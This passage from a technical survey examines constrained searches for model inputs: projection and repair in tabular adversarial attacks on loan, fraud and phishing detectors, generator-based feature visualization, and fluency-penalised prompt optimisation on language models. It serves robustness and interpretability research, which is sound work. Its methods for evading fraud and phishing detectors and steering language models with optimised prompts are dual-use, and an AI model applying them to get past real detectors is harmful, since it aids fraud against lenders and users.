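which comes to $332.14. The model receives the term as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for 36 months and (0, 1) for 60. A credit bureau reports that the applicant has 11 credit accounts, 8 of them open. A gradient step might then change the application as follows:

| Field | Original | After the gradient step | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 | $9,400 | $9,400 |
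| Term | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | (1, 0) |
| Instalment | $332.14 | $325.00 | $312.21 |
| Open accounts | 8 | 11.6 | 8 |
| All accounts | 11 | 11 | 11 |

After the gradient step, the loan term is a mixture of 36 and 60 months, the instalment does not match the amount, and the number of open accounts exceeds the total number of accounts. The repair sets the term to whichever option has the larger value, restores the bureau's records, which the applicant can't edit, and recomputes the instalment. This is not a projection, because the nearest valid application would also have a slightly different amount, but it is quick and satisfies the rules exactly.

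### Repairing during the search or filtering afterwards

The stage at which a search enforces such rules matters a great deal. In *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club. Every attack used ten steps and the same limit on the size of the change. When they ran an unconstrained attack and then filtered the results, an average of 3.7 altered applications both obeyed the rules and changed the model's decision. Recomputing the instalment after every step raised that average to 2,071.0, and also freezing the fields that applicants cannot change raised it to 2,832.3.

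Freezing fields gave the attacker more valid successes, even though it left fewer fields to change. Without freezing, the repair enforced only the instalment formula, and about 27 percent of the applications that changed the decision broke some other rule. With the fields frozen, all of them were valid, and the total number of changed decisions stayed at about 2,830. Freezing had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments. Repairing the categories raised the number of valid successes from 0 to 93.7, and freezing fields cut it to 4.3 because the attacker could no longer change many of the fields the model relied on.

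AURORA, a newer tool described in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026), combines a hard rule with a soft penalty. It rounds values in whole-number fields and repairs categories, then gives less weight to attacks that moved records far from their originals. The weight is 1 up to a threshold distance and falls to 0.1 at twice that distance. The threshold includes the median of each numerical field, so it depends on where the field's zero lies, which has little to do with how large a change is plausible.

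Software can look for rules in the data when nobody has written them down. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) mined combinations of values that almost never occur together, then used a logic solver to remove them from altered records while changing as few fields as possible. On a bank's marketing data, its best set of rules accepted 88.3 percent of real records and caught 75.1 percent of deliberately corrupted ones. A much larger set caught every corrupted record but accepted only 14.4 percent of the real ones.

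They also tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages to match the altered records. Up to about 55 percent of the pages then evaded the detector. Enforcing the mined rules worked no better than changing only a few fields, because the rules missed subtle dependencies between different kinds of links. Generative models are not a safe substitute for rules. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study in which up to 99 percent of generated samples were invalid.

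### Advantages of a fixed boundary

With a hard constraint, a researcher can state in advance what counts as a success. For example, a single counterexample refutes the claim that no change of up to 8 brightness levels alters a label. Teams that attack the same model within the same set can compare their results directly, since none can score higher by accepting stranger inputs. A hard constraint also has no penalty weight to tune, whereas a Lagrangian attack turns the constraint into a penalty and has to adjust its weight during the search. Researchers still have to choose the size of C, but they can debate a limit on brightness changes or a list of frozen fields without knowing the target score.

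These advantages depend on enforcing the constraints exactly, and some constrained attacks only approximate them. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) presents attacks on loan data that fooled the model as often as earlier constrained methods did, but with far smaller constraint violations. It is therefore worth checking whether each final result satisfies the constraints.

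### Crowding at the boundary and stalling

A hard constraint treats all inputs in C as equally acceptable, so the search tends to end at the boundary, on some of the least realistic inputs allowed. A limit that is sensible for each coordinate can allow unrealistic inputs and still exclude real ones. Suppose a box limits each of the 1,000 independent normal numbers from the earlier example to two standard deviations. If the target score rises with every coordinate, the best point is the corner where they all equal 2, which is 63 from the origin, twice as far as real samples. The box also excludes practically all real samples, because about 45 of the 1,000 numbers in a real sample exceed the limit.

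Projection can also undo the gradient step. Suppose the target score is height, C is a sphere and the search starts at the lowest point. The gradient points straight up, so a short step ends inside the sphere, directly above the start, and the projection returns it to where it began. If C were the whole ball, the same steps would reach the top through the interior. The ball is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, but the sphere is not. A little random noise would move the search away from the lowest point, but not necessarily from a local optimum of a more complicated score.

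Categorical features cause the same problem. In the loan example, the gradient step moved the term to (0.7, 0.3) and the repair moved it back to (1, 0). If this happened in every round, the search would never reach 60 months. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid this by adding up the gradients from all rounds and choosing the category with the largest total.

### Failed searches

A failed attack can mean that the model is robust or that the search stalled. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a network using loan applications that it initially classified with 68.3 percent accuracy. An older constrained gradient attack did not lower that accuracy. Their improved attack, which repairs each candidate, adapts its step size and also tries a random starting point, reduced it to 0.2 percent.

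The improved attack also failed on records of network traffic subject to 360 rules, where five models kept their full accuracy. An evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, reduced the accuracy of one model from 96.1 percent to zero. Two more fell to zero when the search ran for 1,000 rounds. The other two withstood the longer search, which may mean they are robust or that the search was still too weak.

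Researchers have also drawn wrong conclusions about the constraints from such failures. One earlier team's attacks on a phishing detector succeeded within the validity rules for at most 60 percent of records, and the team concluded that such rules make models harder to attack. With the same kind of rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6 percent. Gilmer and colleagues were more cautious. When their search found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, they warned that errors might still exist.

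Dropping the constraint does not solve the problem. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) evaluated more than 200 models and found that, under standard training, robustness to unconstrained attacks did not predict robustness to attacks that obey the rules. Reporting how many candidates were valid, as well as how many succeeded, is a better safeguard. In the unconstrained attack on the Lending Club model, only about 0.1 percent of the altered applications obeyed the rules, so the low number of valid successes was weak evidence of robustness. A large number of valid candidates that left the model's decision unchanged would be stronger evidence.

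## Searching only among inputs a generator can produce

Reparameterization writes the input as x = G(z), where G is a fixed function, and searches over z:

maximize f(G(z)) over all z

Every z gives an input that G can produce, so the search needs no projection. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀ∇f(x), where J is the matrix of derivatives of G. A small gradient step in z therefore moves the input by about

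Δx ≈ ε · J Jᵀ ∇f(x)

The choice of G can rule out every input that G cannot produce, and through the matrix JJᵀ it can change the path the search takes among the rest. Some well-known methods only change the path, so they are not hard constraints.

### Changing the coordinates of an image

The weakest useful constraint keeps pixels in range. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write each pixel as

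xᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and search over w. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels after each step would enforce the same limits, but it can disturb optimizers with momentum, which carry part of each step over into the next. Clipping moves the pixel without the optimizer taking account of it. The substitution avoids this and works with Adam, the optimizer that Carlini and Wagner found fastest.

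The substitution also slows the search near black and white. The derivative of x with respect to w is 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. Plain gradient ascent multiplies by this derivative twice, so for the same slope in the target score, the bright pixel moves about 640 times less than the grey one. The search can still reach static, because the substitution excludes almost nothing that an image file could contain.

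The Fourier coordinates that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommend in *Feature Visualization* exclude nothing. Fel and colleagues write them as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z holds one complex number for each spatial frequency, w boosts the low frequencies, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into pixels. Every image can be written this way. The method also shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random during the search, which favours images whose score stays high under these changes. On recent vision transformers, the resulting images still contain the excess fine detail described earlier.

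### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

Fel and colleagues developed magnitude constrained optimization, or MACO, to remove that excess. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, the strength of that frequency in the image, and a phase φ, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore sets the magnitudes to their average over real photographs and searches only over the phases:

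φ* = argmax E[ f(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))) ], with r = the mean of |F(x)| over photographs x

The expectation is over random changes τ, which add a little noise and crop the image to about a quarter of its size. The formula has no penalty weight.

As a definition of realism, the constraint is too strict because hardly any photograph has exactly the average magnitude at every frequency. It is also too loose because it allows images with random phases, which look like cloudy noise.

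Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over pixels, using 500 optimized images per method and model, each for a different ImageNet class. Their plausibility score is the distance to the nearest real image of the class, measured in a network's internal features. Lower is better for both scores in the table.

| Model | Plausibility: MACO | Fourier | Pixels | FID: MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
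|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 | 1815 | 1866 | 230.7 | 250.3 | 247.1 |
| ViT | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 | 241.7 | 257.8 | 268.6 |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 | 1837 | 1933 | 312.7 | 318.2 | 346.4 |

MACO was best throughout, but its lead over the Fourier method was much smaller in FID and was less than 2 percent on ResNetV2. Six other classifiers recognized the intended class in 48 to 97 percent of MACO's images, depending on the pair of models, and in 20 to 64 percent of the Fourier images.

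A study with 174 participants tested whether the images help people predict a model's behaviour. In each of 57 trials, participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one they thought activated a given unit more. People who saw MACO images had 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with a group that saw no optimized images. When a mask hid the parts of the MACO images that mattered least to the search, the odds were twice those of the same comparison group. Fourier images did not significantly improve the odds. All the units stood for named classes such as "peacock" or "broccoli", so anyone who recognized the class could pick the copy in which the object was still visible. The study is therefore good evidence that MACO images are recognizable, but weaker evidence that they reveal anything new about a model.

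Fel and colleagues also removed the parts of the method one after another on FlexiViT. The plausibility scores in this test are on a different scale from those above.

| Method | Activation | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 571.7 | 211.0 |
| without the mask | 5.05 | 617.9 | 208.1 |
| also without cropping | 8.18 | 680.1 | 299.2 |
| also without noise | 11.7 | 707.3 | 324.5 |
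| Fourier | 3.22 | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| without random changes | 12.4 | 735.9 | 312.5 |

Within each method, images became more plausible as their activation fell. The magnitude constraint did little by itself. Without cropping and noise, MACO reached almost the same activation as the unrestrained Fourier search, with a slightly better plausibility score and a worse FID. With cropping and noise, the full MACO method beat the full Fourier method on both plausibility and activation.

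Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image does not necessarily explain a network. A model may respond to patterns that natural photographs lack, and an image showing those patterns would score worse on both measures. They also cite research in which real examples helped people understand networks better than optimized images did.

### Codes of a learned generator

A trained generator can impose much more structure than a fixed spectrum, and two kinds are common in this work. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into codes and rebuild them, and the half that rebuilds them serves as G.

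Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, applied this approach to feature visualization. They used a generator trained to reconstruct photographs from the internal activations of an image classifier, CaffeNet, and searched for activations that made it produce a picture that strongly activated a chosen unit. The pictures were repeated fragments of objects when the generator used activations from early layers, in which each number describes a small patch. Activations from a later layer, in which each number depends on the whole image, produced coherent and almost photographic pictures. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated the unit and how recognizable it was.

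For adversarial examples, a generator removes the need to start from an existing photograph. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a GAN that takes a code z and a class, such as the digit 3, and draws an image of that class. They searched for codes that minimize

−log f(target | x) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(source | x)

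where x = G(z, source) and m is the number of values in the code. The first term rewards the attacked classifier's confidence in a wrong class. The second keeps the code close to a random starting code z⁰, so that different starts give different images. The third rewards a second classifier, c, for recognizing the intended class.

Because there was no original image to supply the correct label, Song and colleagues asked five people to label each result and took the majority vote. They first attacked a classifier with a certified defence, a proof that, for 94.2 percent of test digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter its answer. People gave the intended label to 88.8 percent of the generated images that fooled this classifier. The proof still holds because it covers only small changes to existing images, while the attack generates new ones. Against three other classifiers, all trained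 on adversarial examples, the attack had success rates between 84 and 91 percent.

The generated images were recognizable, but people could often tell them from real ones. When shown a generated digit next to a real one, people picked out the generated one 77 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They spotted digits with ordinary pixel changes 88 to 93 percent of the time when those changes were made large enough to fool the classifiers about as often as the generated digits did. *AT-GAN* (2019) adds that agreement from the second classifier cannot guarantee that an image looks realistic to people, so the method also needs the human check.

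Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, searched over two codes at once, looking for a pair of nearly identical images that a classifier treats differently:

maximize loss(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ d

They stress that neither image has to be real or even close to a real one. DefenseGAN is a defence that replaces each input with the nearest image a GAN can produce. To attack it, they therefore also required the generated image to stay within a small distance of a given test image. Their attack cut DefenseGAN's accuracy to 3 percent, compared with 55 percent under an earlier attack. This result does not show whether models hardened against such inputs also resist ordinary attacks.

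### Normalizing flows and the flow theorem

A normalizing flow is a generator that can also run in reverse, from input to code. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines it as an invertible, differentiable map from a simple distribution, such as a standard normal, to the distribution of the data. Every input has exactly one code, which contains as many numbers as the input.

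In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) compute the code of an image, run gradient ascent on it until a classifier confidently assigns the desired label, and turn the new code back into an image. ("Diffeomorphic" means smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse.) Their theorem concerns the matrix JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the map from codes to images. If the data fill a thin band around a manifold and the flow fits them well, the part of JJᵀ that points away from the manifold shrinks to zero as the band gets thinner, while the part along the manifold does not. A small gradient step in code space then moves the image along the manifold. *Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021) gave an earlier version of this link between gradient ascent in code space and in image space.

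The two-coordinate example from the beginning shows the effect. There a had a standard deviation of 1, b had one of 0.01, and the target score was a + b. A flow that fits these data is a = z₁, b = 0.01 · z₂, which gives

JJᵀ = diag(1, 0.0001)

The gradient in input space is (1, 1), but the step is in the direction (1, 0.0001), so the search moves 10,000 times further along A than along B.

The theorem describes the direction of small steps and does not bound where a long search ends. A flow is invertible, so it can produce every input, including static, and the highest-scoring inputs stay the same. If the target score in the example were −(b − 1)², its maximum would lie at b = 1, 100 standard deviations from the centre. Ascent on the code would still reach this maximum, but in about 10,000 times as many steps as ascent on the input. Whether the result is realistic therefore depends on when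 the search stops, or on a separate limit on the code.

Dombrowski and colleagues extend the approach to generators that are only approximately invertible. These generators have fewer code values than pixels, so they cannot produce every input.

### Diffusion models

If a diffusion model adds no randomness during denoising, its output is a function G of the starting noise, which serves as the latent code. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) searches over such a code by gradient descent. It sets the gradient to zero outside selected regions so that only a few parts of the picture change.

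More often, researchers leave the starting noise alone and use guidance, which pushes the picture towards a higher score during denoising. The method in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) adds noise to a photograph, then steers the denoising with one loss for the desired label and another for similarity to the original. If the label does not change, the method repeats the process with a larger weight on the label loss, going from 8 to 10 to 15 before it stops.

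Guidance is closer to a soft penalty than to reparameterization, because each guidance step can move the picture away from anything the model would produce unaided. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) measured this drift for one feature of the image model DINOv3, using the kernel inception distance, which, like FID, compares two sets of images. Two unguided sets of 2,000 pictures were 0.32 apart. The distance from unguided to guided pictures was 29.7 when the guided set's mean activation was 6.2, 49.5 when it was 10.3, and 64.7 when it was 16.2. Some of this drift is intended, since pictures that activate a rare feature should differ from average ones, and the distance does not separate the intended drift from loss of realism.

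### Codes outside the normal range

Many generators are trained on codes whose values are independent standard normal numbers. Like the lists of 1,000 normal numbers discussed earlier, nearly all such codes lie in a thin shell, which for 512 values has a radius of about √512 ≈ 22.6. A search over z can leave this shell, and training does not constrain what the generator produces from a code with a norm of 60. The range of G over all codes may be much larger than the set of pictures it normally produces, so the search also needs a constraint on the code.

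A penalty on the norm is common, but a strong penalty pulls the code out of the shell towards the origin. Rescaling the code to a norm of 22.6 after every step avoids this, and limits on the individual values exclude some unusual codes that have the right norm.

Nguyen and colleagues used activations of CaffeNet as codes, so they had no known distribution to rely on. They ran real photographs through the network, measured the usual range of each activation and clipped the code to between zero and three standard deviations, which improved the pictures substantially. They also subtracted a small penalty, 0.005 times the norm of the code. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) adds an energy term to the classification loss that penalizes the whole path of codes from the original image to the changed one. Searches that appear to use only a hard constraint therefore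 often include a projection or a soft penalty as well.

Staying close to a normal code does not prevent adversarial results. Song and colleagues point out that if the score is roughly linear in the code, shifting each of m values by a small ε in the favourable direction changes the score in proportion to ε · m. The same argument explains adversarial changes to pixels. A code has fewer values than an image has pixels, but small shifts to 512 values can still add up to a large change in the score.

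### Generators that can produce too much

A flexible generator can produce things that were never in its training data. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) searched for inputs that would make StyleGAN, a GAN trained only on human faces, reproduce given pictures. StyleGAN normally feeds the same vector of 512 numbers to all 18 of its adjustable layers, and searching over that single vector did not reproduce the pictures well. When the search allowed a different vector for each layer, 9,216 numbers in all, the generator could reproduce cats, dogs, cars and paintings with reasonable quality. It also reproduced faces with parts missing, without filling those parts in.

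They suspect that the early layers produce something like a face and the later layers cover it. Faint outlines of faces appear in pictures halfway between two objects of different kinds, which supports this.

The codes of these pictures were unusually far from the code of the average face. The average distance was 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. For shifted, rotated or resized faces it was between 38 and 49, so a limit of about 60 would have separated faces from everything else in this test. But the test covered only 25 pictures, and Abdal and colleagues were trying to reproduce given images, not to raise a model's score. Their result shows that a search could reach a car through a face generator, but not how often it would.

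### Generators that can produce too little

The opposite failure occurs when the generator cannot produce what the unit responds to. The search then returns the best picture the generator can produce, and we can't tell from that picture that a better one exists outside the generator's range.

Searching over text prompts for an image generator limits the results to pictures that some prompt can produce, but many visual patterns have no good description. For a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, Zhou and colleagues searched over prompts made of ordinary words. The best picture reached an activation of 1.4, whereas the other methods reached about 15. One of those methods, which replaced the words in the prompt with freely adjustable vectors, reached 16.5. The limitation therefore applies to prompts made of words, not to every search through a text-controlled generator.

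Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to an information bottleneck, meaning that a prompt cannot carry enough detail to specify the pattern. A stalled search could produce the same result, and the method was unstable in their tests. The figure of 1.4 also comes from a single feature. To distinguish the two explanations, one could check whether the generator can reproduce the real photographs that activate the unit most. If it can't, the problem is the generator's range.

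A high activation doesn't prove that the range is adequate either. The adjustable vectors reached high activations on many features, but the pictures often differed in content from the real photographs that activated the same features. When Zhou and colleagues guided a diffusion model trained only on faces instead of one trained on ImageNet, one measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. Neither measures whether the pictures show what the feature responds to.

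### What comes from the model and what from the generator

Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture synthesized for a "lawn mower" unit contains grass, the grass probably helps activate the unit, whereas grass in a real photograph might be incidental. But a generator trained on photographs may draw grass under a lawn mower because lawn mowers usually stand on grass. Painting out the grass and measuring the activation again would help show whether the unit responds to it in that picture.

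The picture alone can't show whether the unit responds to the grass, because the search uses the model's gradient only through Jᵀ∇f, and multiplying by Jᵀ discards the part of the gradient in directions that the generator cannot produce. If no small change to the code removes the grass while keeping the mower, the grass can stay in the picture even if it has no effect on the unit. Two models whose gradients always differ only in the discarded directions will yield the same picture from the same start.

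The pictures depend on the network being studied as well as on the generator. When Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on scrambled, recoloured or blurred photographs, the same generator produced pictures with those defects. The generator had been trained to turn CaffeNet's activations into images, and its pictures were less clear for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose designs differ from CaffeNet's. A blurry picture of a ResNet unit may therefore reflect a poor match with the generator, although Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that gradients may pass less well through deeper networks.

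MACO makes it easier than a learned generator does to tell which features of an image come from the search. It takes the Fourier magnitudes from photographs, so a natural balance of coarse and fine detail is no evidence about the model, while the search determines the arrangement of shapes. With a learned generator, shapes, colours and background can each come from either the generator or the search.

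## Soft penalties and the choice of their weight

With a soft penalty, the search may use any input but has to pay for unrealistic ones:

x* = argmax f(x) − λR(x)

The realism measure R(x) grows as the input becomes less realistic. With a penalty weight of λ, the search accepts one more unit of R only if the target score f rises by more than λ. At λ = 0, the penalty has no effect. As λ grows, the result approaches the input with the lowest R, regardless of which model is under study.

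The result of the search depends heavily on R, as the two-coordinate example from the beginning shows. In that example, the standard deviation was 1 for a and 0.01 for b, and the target score f was a + b. Suppose R is the negative log density of the data, which is ½(a² + b²/0.0001) plus a constant. Maximizing f − λR then gives a = 1/λ and b = 0.0001/λ. With λ = 1, the search ends at an ordinary point, one standard deviation out along A and almost at the centre of B. With λ = 0.1, it ends ten standard deviations out along A, where there are no data.

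If R is instead half the squared length, ½(a² + b²), the best point is a = b = 1/λ, which for λ = 1 is 100 standard deviations out along B. Raising λ to 50 brings b back to two standard deviations, but it also shrinks a to 0.02 and the score to 0.04. Changing λ cannot correct for an R that ignores how the data vary.

### The penalty as a prior

Maximizing f − λR is the same as maximizing exp(f(x)) · exp(−λR(x)), where the second factor acts as a prior probability for x. Zhou and colleagues point out that the search returns the mode, or highest point, of this product, with exp(−λR) standing in for the distribution of real images. For example, penalizing the sum of squared pixel values amounts to assuming that pixels are independent and normally distributed with variance 1/(2λ).

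Bayes' rule fixes the weight when f is the log probability that a classifier gives to a label and R is −log p(x). Setting λ = 1 then makes the objective equal to log p(x | label) plus a constant. The activation of an internal unit is not a log probability, so Bayes' rule does not fix the weight when f is such an activation.

Four penalties are common:

| Penalty | R(x) | What it favours if f plays no part |
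|---|---|---|
| Norm | Sum of squared pixel values | A blank image with all values at zero |
| Smoothness (total variation) | Sum of differences between neighbouring pixels | Any blank image |
| Feature statistics | Gap between a network's internal activations on x and on real images | An image with the usual mix of features |
| Mean cross-entropy | −(1/n) log P(x) for a text of n tokens | Predictable, often repetitive text |

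*SALVE* (2025), a method for editing image classifiers, uses both the norm penalty and the smoothness penalty when it visualizes sparse-autoencoder features. It also randomly transforms the image at every step, which discourages fine-grained artifacts without adding a term to the objective.

The cross-entropy penalty is a weaker prior than it looks because it is averaged over tokens. For a prompt of n tokens, a weight of λ multiplies the log probability of the text by λ/n. With twelve tokens, λ = 1 uses only the twelfth root of the probability, and the full log prior would need λ = 12.

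Maximizing density also produces the blank images and loops listed in the last column of the table. One way to avoid them is to sample from a distribution that combines the score with the prior, instead of searching for its highest point. Zhou and colleagues chose the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the natural image distribution p among those that reach a given average activation. It is proportional to p(x) · exp(βf(x)). Its highest point is the input that maximizes f − λR with R = −log p and λ = 1/β, but typical samples can look quite different from that point. They approximated the distribution with a guided diffusion model. For each of 100 features, four people rated how clearly sets of four images shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The samples averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for images from MACO, the method with fixed Fourier magnitudes. Zhou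 and colleagues concede that a prior taken from natural images may miss evidence that matters to the model but doesn't look natural.

### Why one weight does not suit every unit

The weight λ converts units of R into units of f, and the scale of f is often arbitrary. In a network with rectified linear units, one could double a unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output. The same λ would then restrain the search half as much. Cardoso and colleagues found that in the language model Gemma 2 2B, the highest activations on real text differ from feature to feature and are typically much larger in later layers.

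Rescaling would not solve the whole problem, because units also differ in how much strange inputs raise their activation. Thompson and colleagues list the best prompts they found for six neurons of Pythia-12B at different levels of fluency. For one neuron in layer 17, stranger text hardly raises the activation, and of the listed prompts λ = 0.5 selects "Underground™ is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", with a perplexity of 88. For a neuron in layer 2, stranger text keeps raising the activation, and the same weight selects "Record Company) and other discoursing folkspackage.[^", with a perplexity of 2,057.

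### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing λ in advance, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), searches with several weights at once and leaves the choice to the user. It keeps one prompt for each of eight weights between 0.1 and 10, with each weight about twice the one before. It shortlists replacement tokens using the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty. Each round, it makes 32 altered copies of every prompt, then keeps the best of all 256 candidates for each weight.

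A prompt found under one weight can therefore replace the prompt kept for another, and the same prompt can be kept for several weights. Forbidding such duplicates made the results substantially worse. Every 30 rounds, the method picks a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps only the best prompt for that weight and restarts from it. Ten rounds after a restart, the prompts are typically better at every level of fluency than they were before it.

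The result is an estimate of the trade-off curve, which gives the best target score at each level of realism. In the search for prompts that make Pythia-12B predict "dog", the estimated curve consisted of seven prompts. The target score in this search was the margin of "dog" over the most likely other word.

| Prompt | Score | Mean cross-entropy | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 4.28 | above 10.9 |
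| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 4.51 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 1.13 | 4.54 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 5.34 | 0.71 to 2.7 |
| canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 3.59 | 5.83 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 4.57 | 8.81 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
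| A jumble of word fragments beginning with "canine" | 4.62 | 9.84 | below 0.05 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Two prompts tie when λ equals the difference in their scores divided by the difference in their cross-entropies. For the fourth and fifth prompts, that is 0.35/0.50, or about 0.7. The weight is therefore the slope of the trade-off curve at the chosen point. Here the curve is steep at first and then flattens. Raising the cross-entropy from 4.54 to 5.34 gains 2.1 points of score, while raising it from 5.83 to 8.81 gains only 1 point.

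For twelve-token pieces of real text, the mean cross-entropy averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore count a prompt as within the distribution if its cross-entropy is below about 6, two standard deviations above the average. By that rule the best "dog" prompt is the fifth, though a person would be unlikely to write it. The penalty also had to be combined with a hard ban on prompts containing "dog", because without the ban the search often just repeated the word.

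One run gives a poor estimate of the curve. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times from different random prompts on a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". The highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. At activations below about 5, this neuron also responds to many unrelated texts, so an unlucky run could miss its main pattern. A low curve for one unit may therefore reflect a weak search. Merging several runs gives a better estimate.

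The curve can also show how much of a search's success depends on strange text. Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that pushed the model's internal state in randomly chosen directions, 50 in each of seven layers. Prompts with no limit on cross-entropy went further in these directions than the best examples from 100 million tokens of real text. When cross-entropy was kept below 6, the real examples did slightly better. The search did better on the "for example" neuron, where optimized prompts with a cross-entropy of 4 exceeded the activations in real text by 1 to 1.5. It also produced the misspelling "exmaple", which would have taken a large dataset to find.

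### Later uses of the curve

Saini, Tang and Liu (*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, 2026) used EPO with 100 penalty weights to find prompts that make chat models less sycophantic. The most effective prompts were often fragments that mixed several languages. They therefore treat low cross-entropy as a measure of closeness to the model's training text, not of readability, and report results along the whole curve without a cut-off. Starting from a short natural phrase instead of random tokens gave more fluent prompts that were nearly as effective.

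*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) accepts prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. It sets a lower limit because very low values often mean that the text repeats a word. On a sample of its prompts, people's fluency ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy. But the upper limit is generous. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, and the sixth "dog" prompt, with its stray brackets, would pass if the same limit applied to Pythia's scores.

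Graham and colleagues also combined the penalty with occasional repairs. Every 15 rounds, their variant of EPO freezes the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus some others chosen at random, and a second language model rewrites the rest. This resembles projection, since it returns the prompt to fluent text after the search has moved away from it. Within the accepted range, the variant reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60 percent of features and a lower one on 37 percent.

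### ADAPT: a penalty that starts late

A fluency penalty can stop a search from exploring if it applies from the first round. ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, begins without gradients, by extending short texts with likely next tokens and keeping those with the highest activation. It then replaces tokens one at a time and scores a prompt x in round t as

f(x) − λₜ · max(0, H(x) − τ), with λₜ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid)))

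where H is the mean cross-entropy and τ a threshold. The weight follows an S-shaped curve: it is near zero at first, reaches half its maximum in round t_mid and then levels off, with s setting how fast it rises. Prompts below the threshold pay nothing, so the penalty does not push fluent text towards repetition.

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT, EPO and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which has no penalty, on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70.4 percent of features and a higher one than EPO on 78.6 percent. Greedy Coordinate Gradient beat EPO on 63.2 percent, whereas Graham and colleagues had found EPO ahead on 92.4 percent. But Graham and colleagues considered only prompts within their cross-entropy range, which excludes most of what Greedy Coordinate Gradient produces, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activation alone.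 Cardoso and colleagues also gave Greedy Coordinate Gradient six independent prompts, whereas EPO used the same effort on variations of a few.

Cardoso and colleagues tested two possible benefits of a penalty. One is that it might steer the search away from gibberish dead ends and so reach higher activations. They added a constant penalty to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and ran it on 50 features chosen to be difficult. Higher weights lowered the activation across the whole set, which counts against this idea.

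A penalty might also make prompts easier to interpret. In the ratings of 60 features described earlier, raters scored each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). Adding a penalty with λ = 1 did not significantly change the scores. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher, but its penalty may not be the reason, because ADAPT also differs from the other two methods in its starting prompts and how it chooses replacements.

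This is good evidence that a fixed weight of 1 is not worth using for these features, but weaker evidence against fluency penalties in general. Fifty of the 60 features came from the last three layers, where activations tend to be largest, so a weight of 1 may have been too small to matter for many of them. The raters saw no prompts that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produced with a larger fixed weight.

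### VITAL: matching the statistics of real images

For images, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further and drops the target score. It starts from noise and changes the image until its activations inside the network are distributed like those of about 50 reference images. For a unit that stands for a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For other units, they are the patches of training images that activate the unit most.

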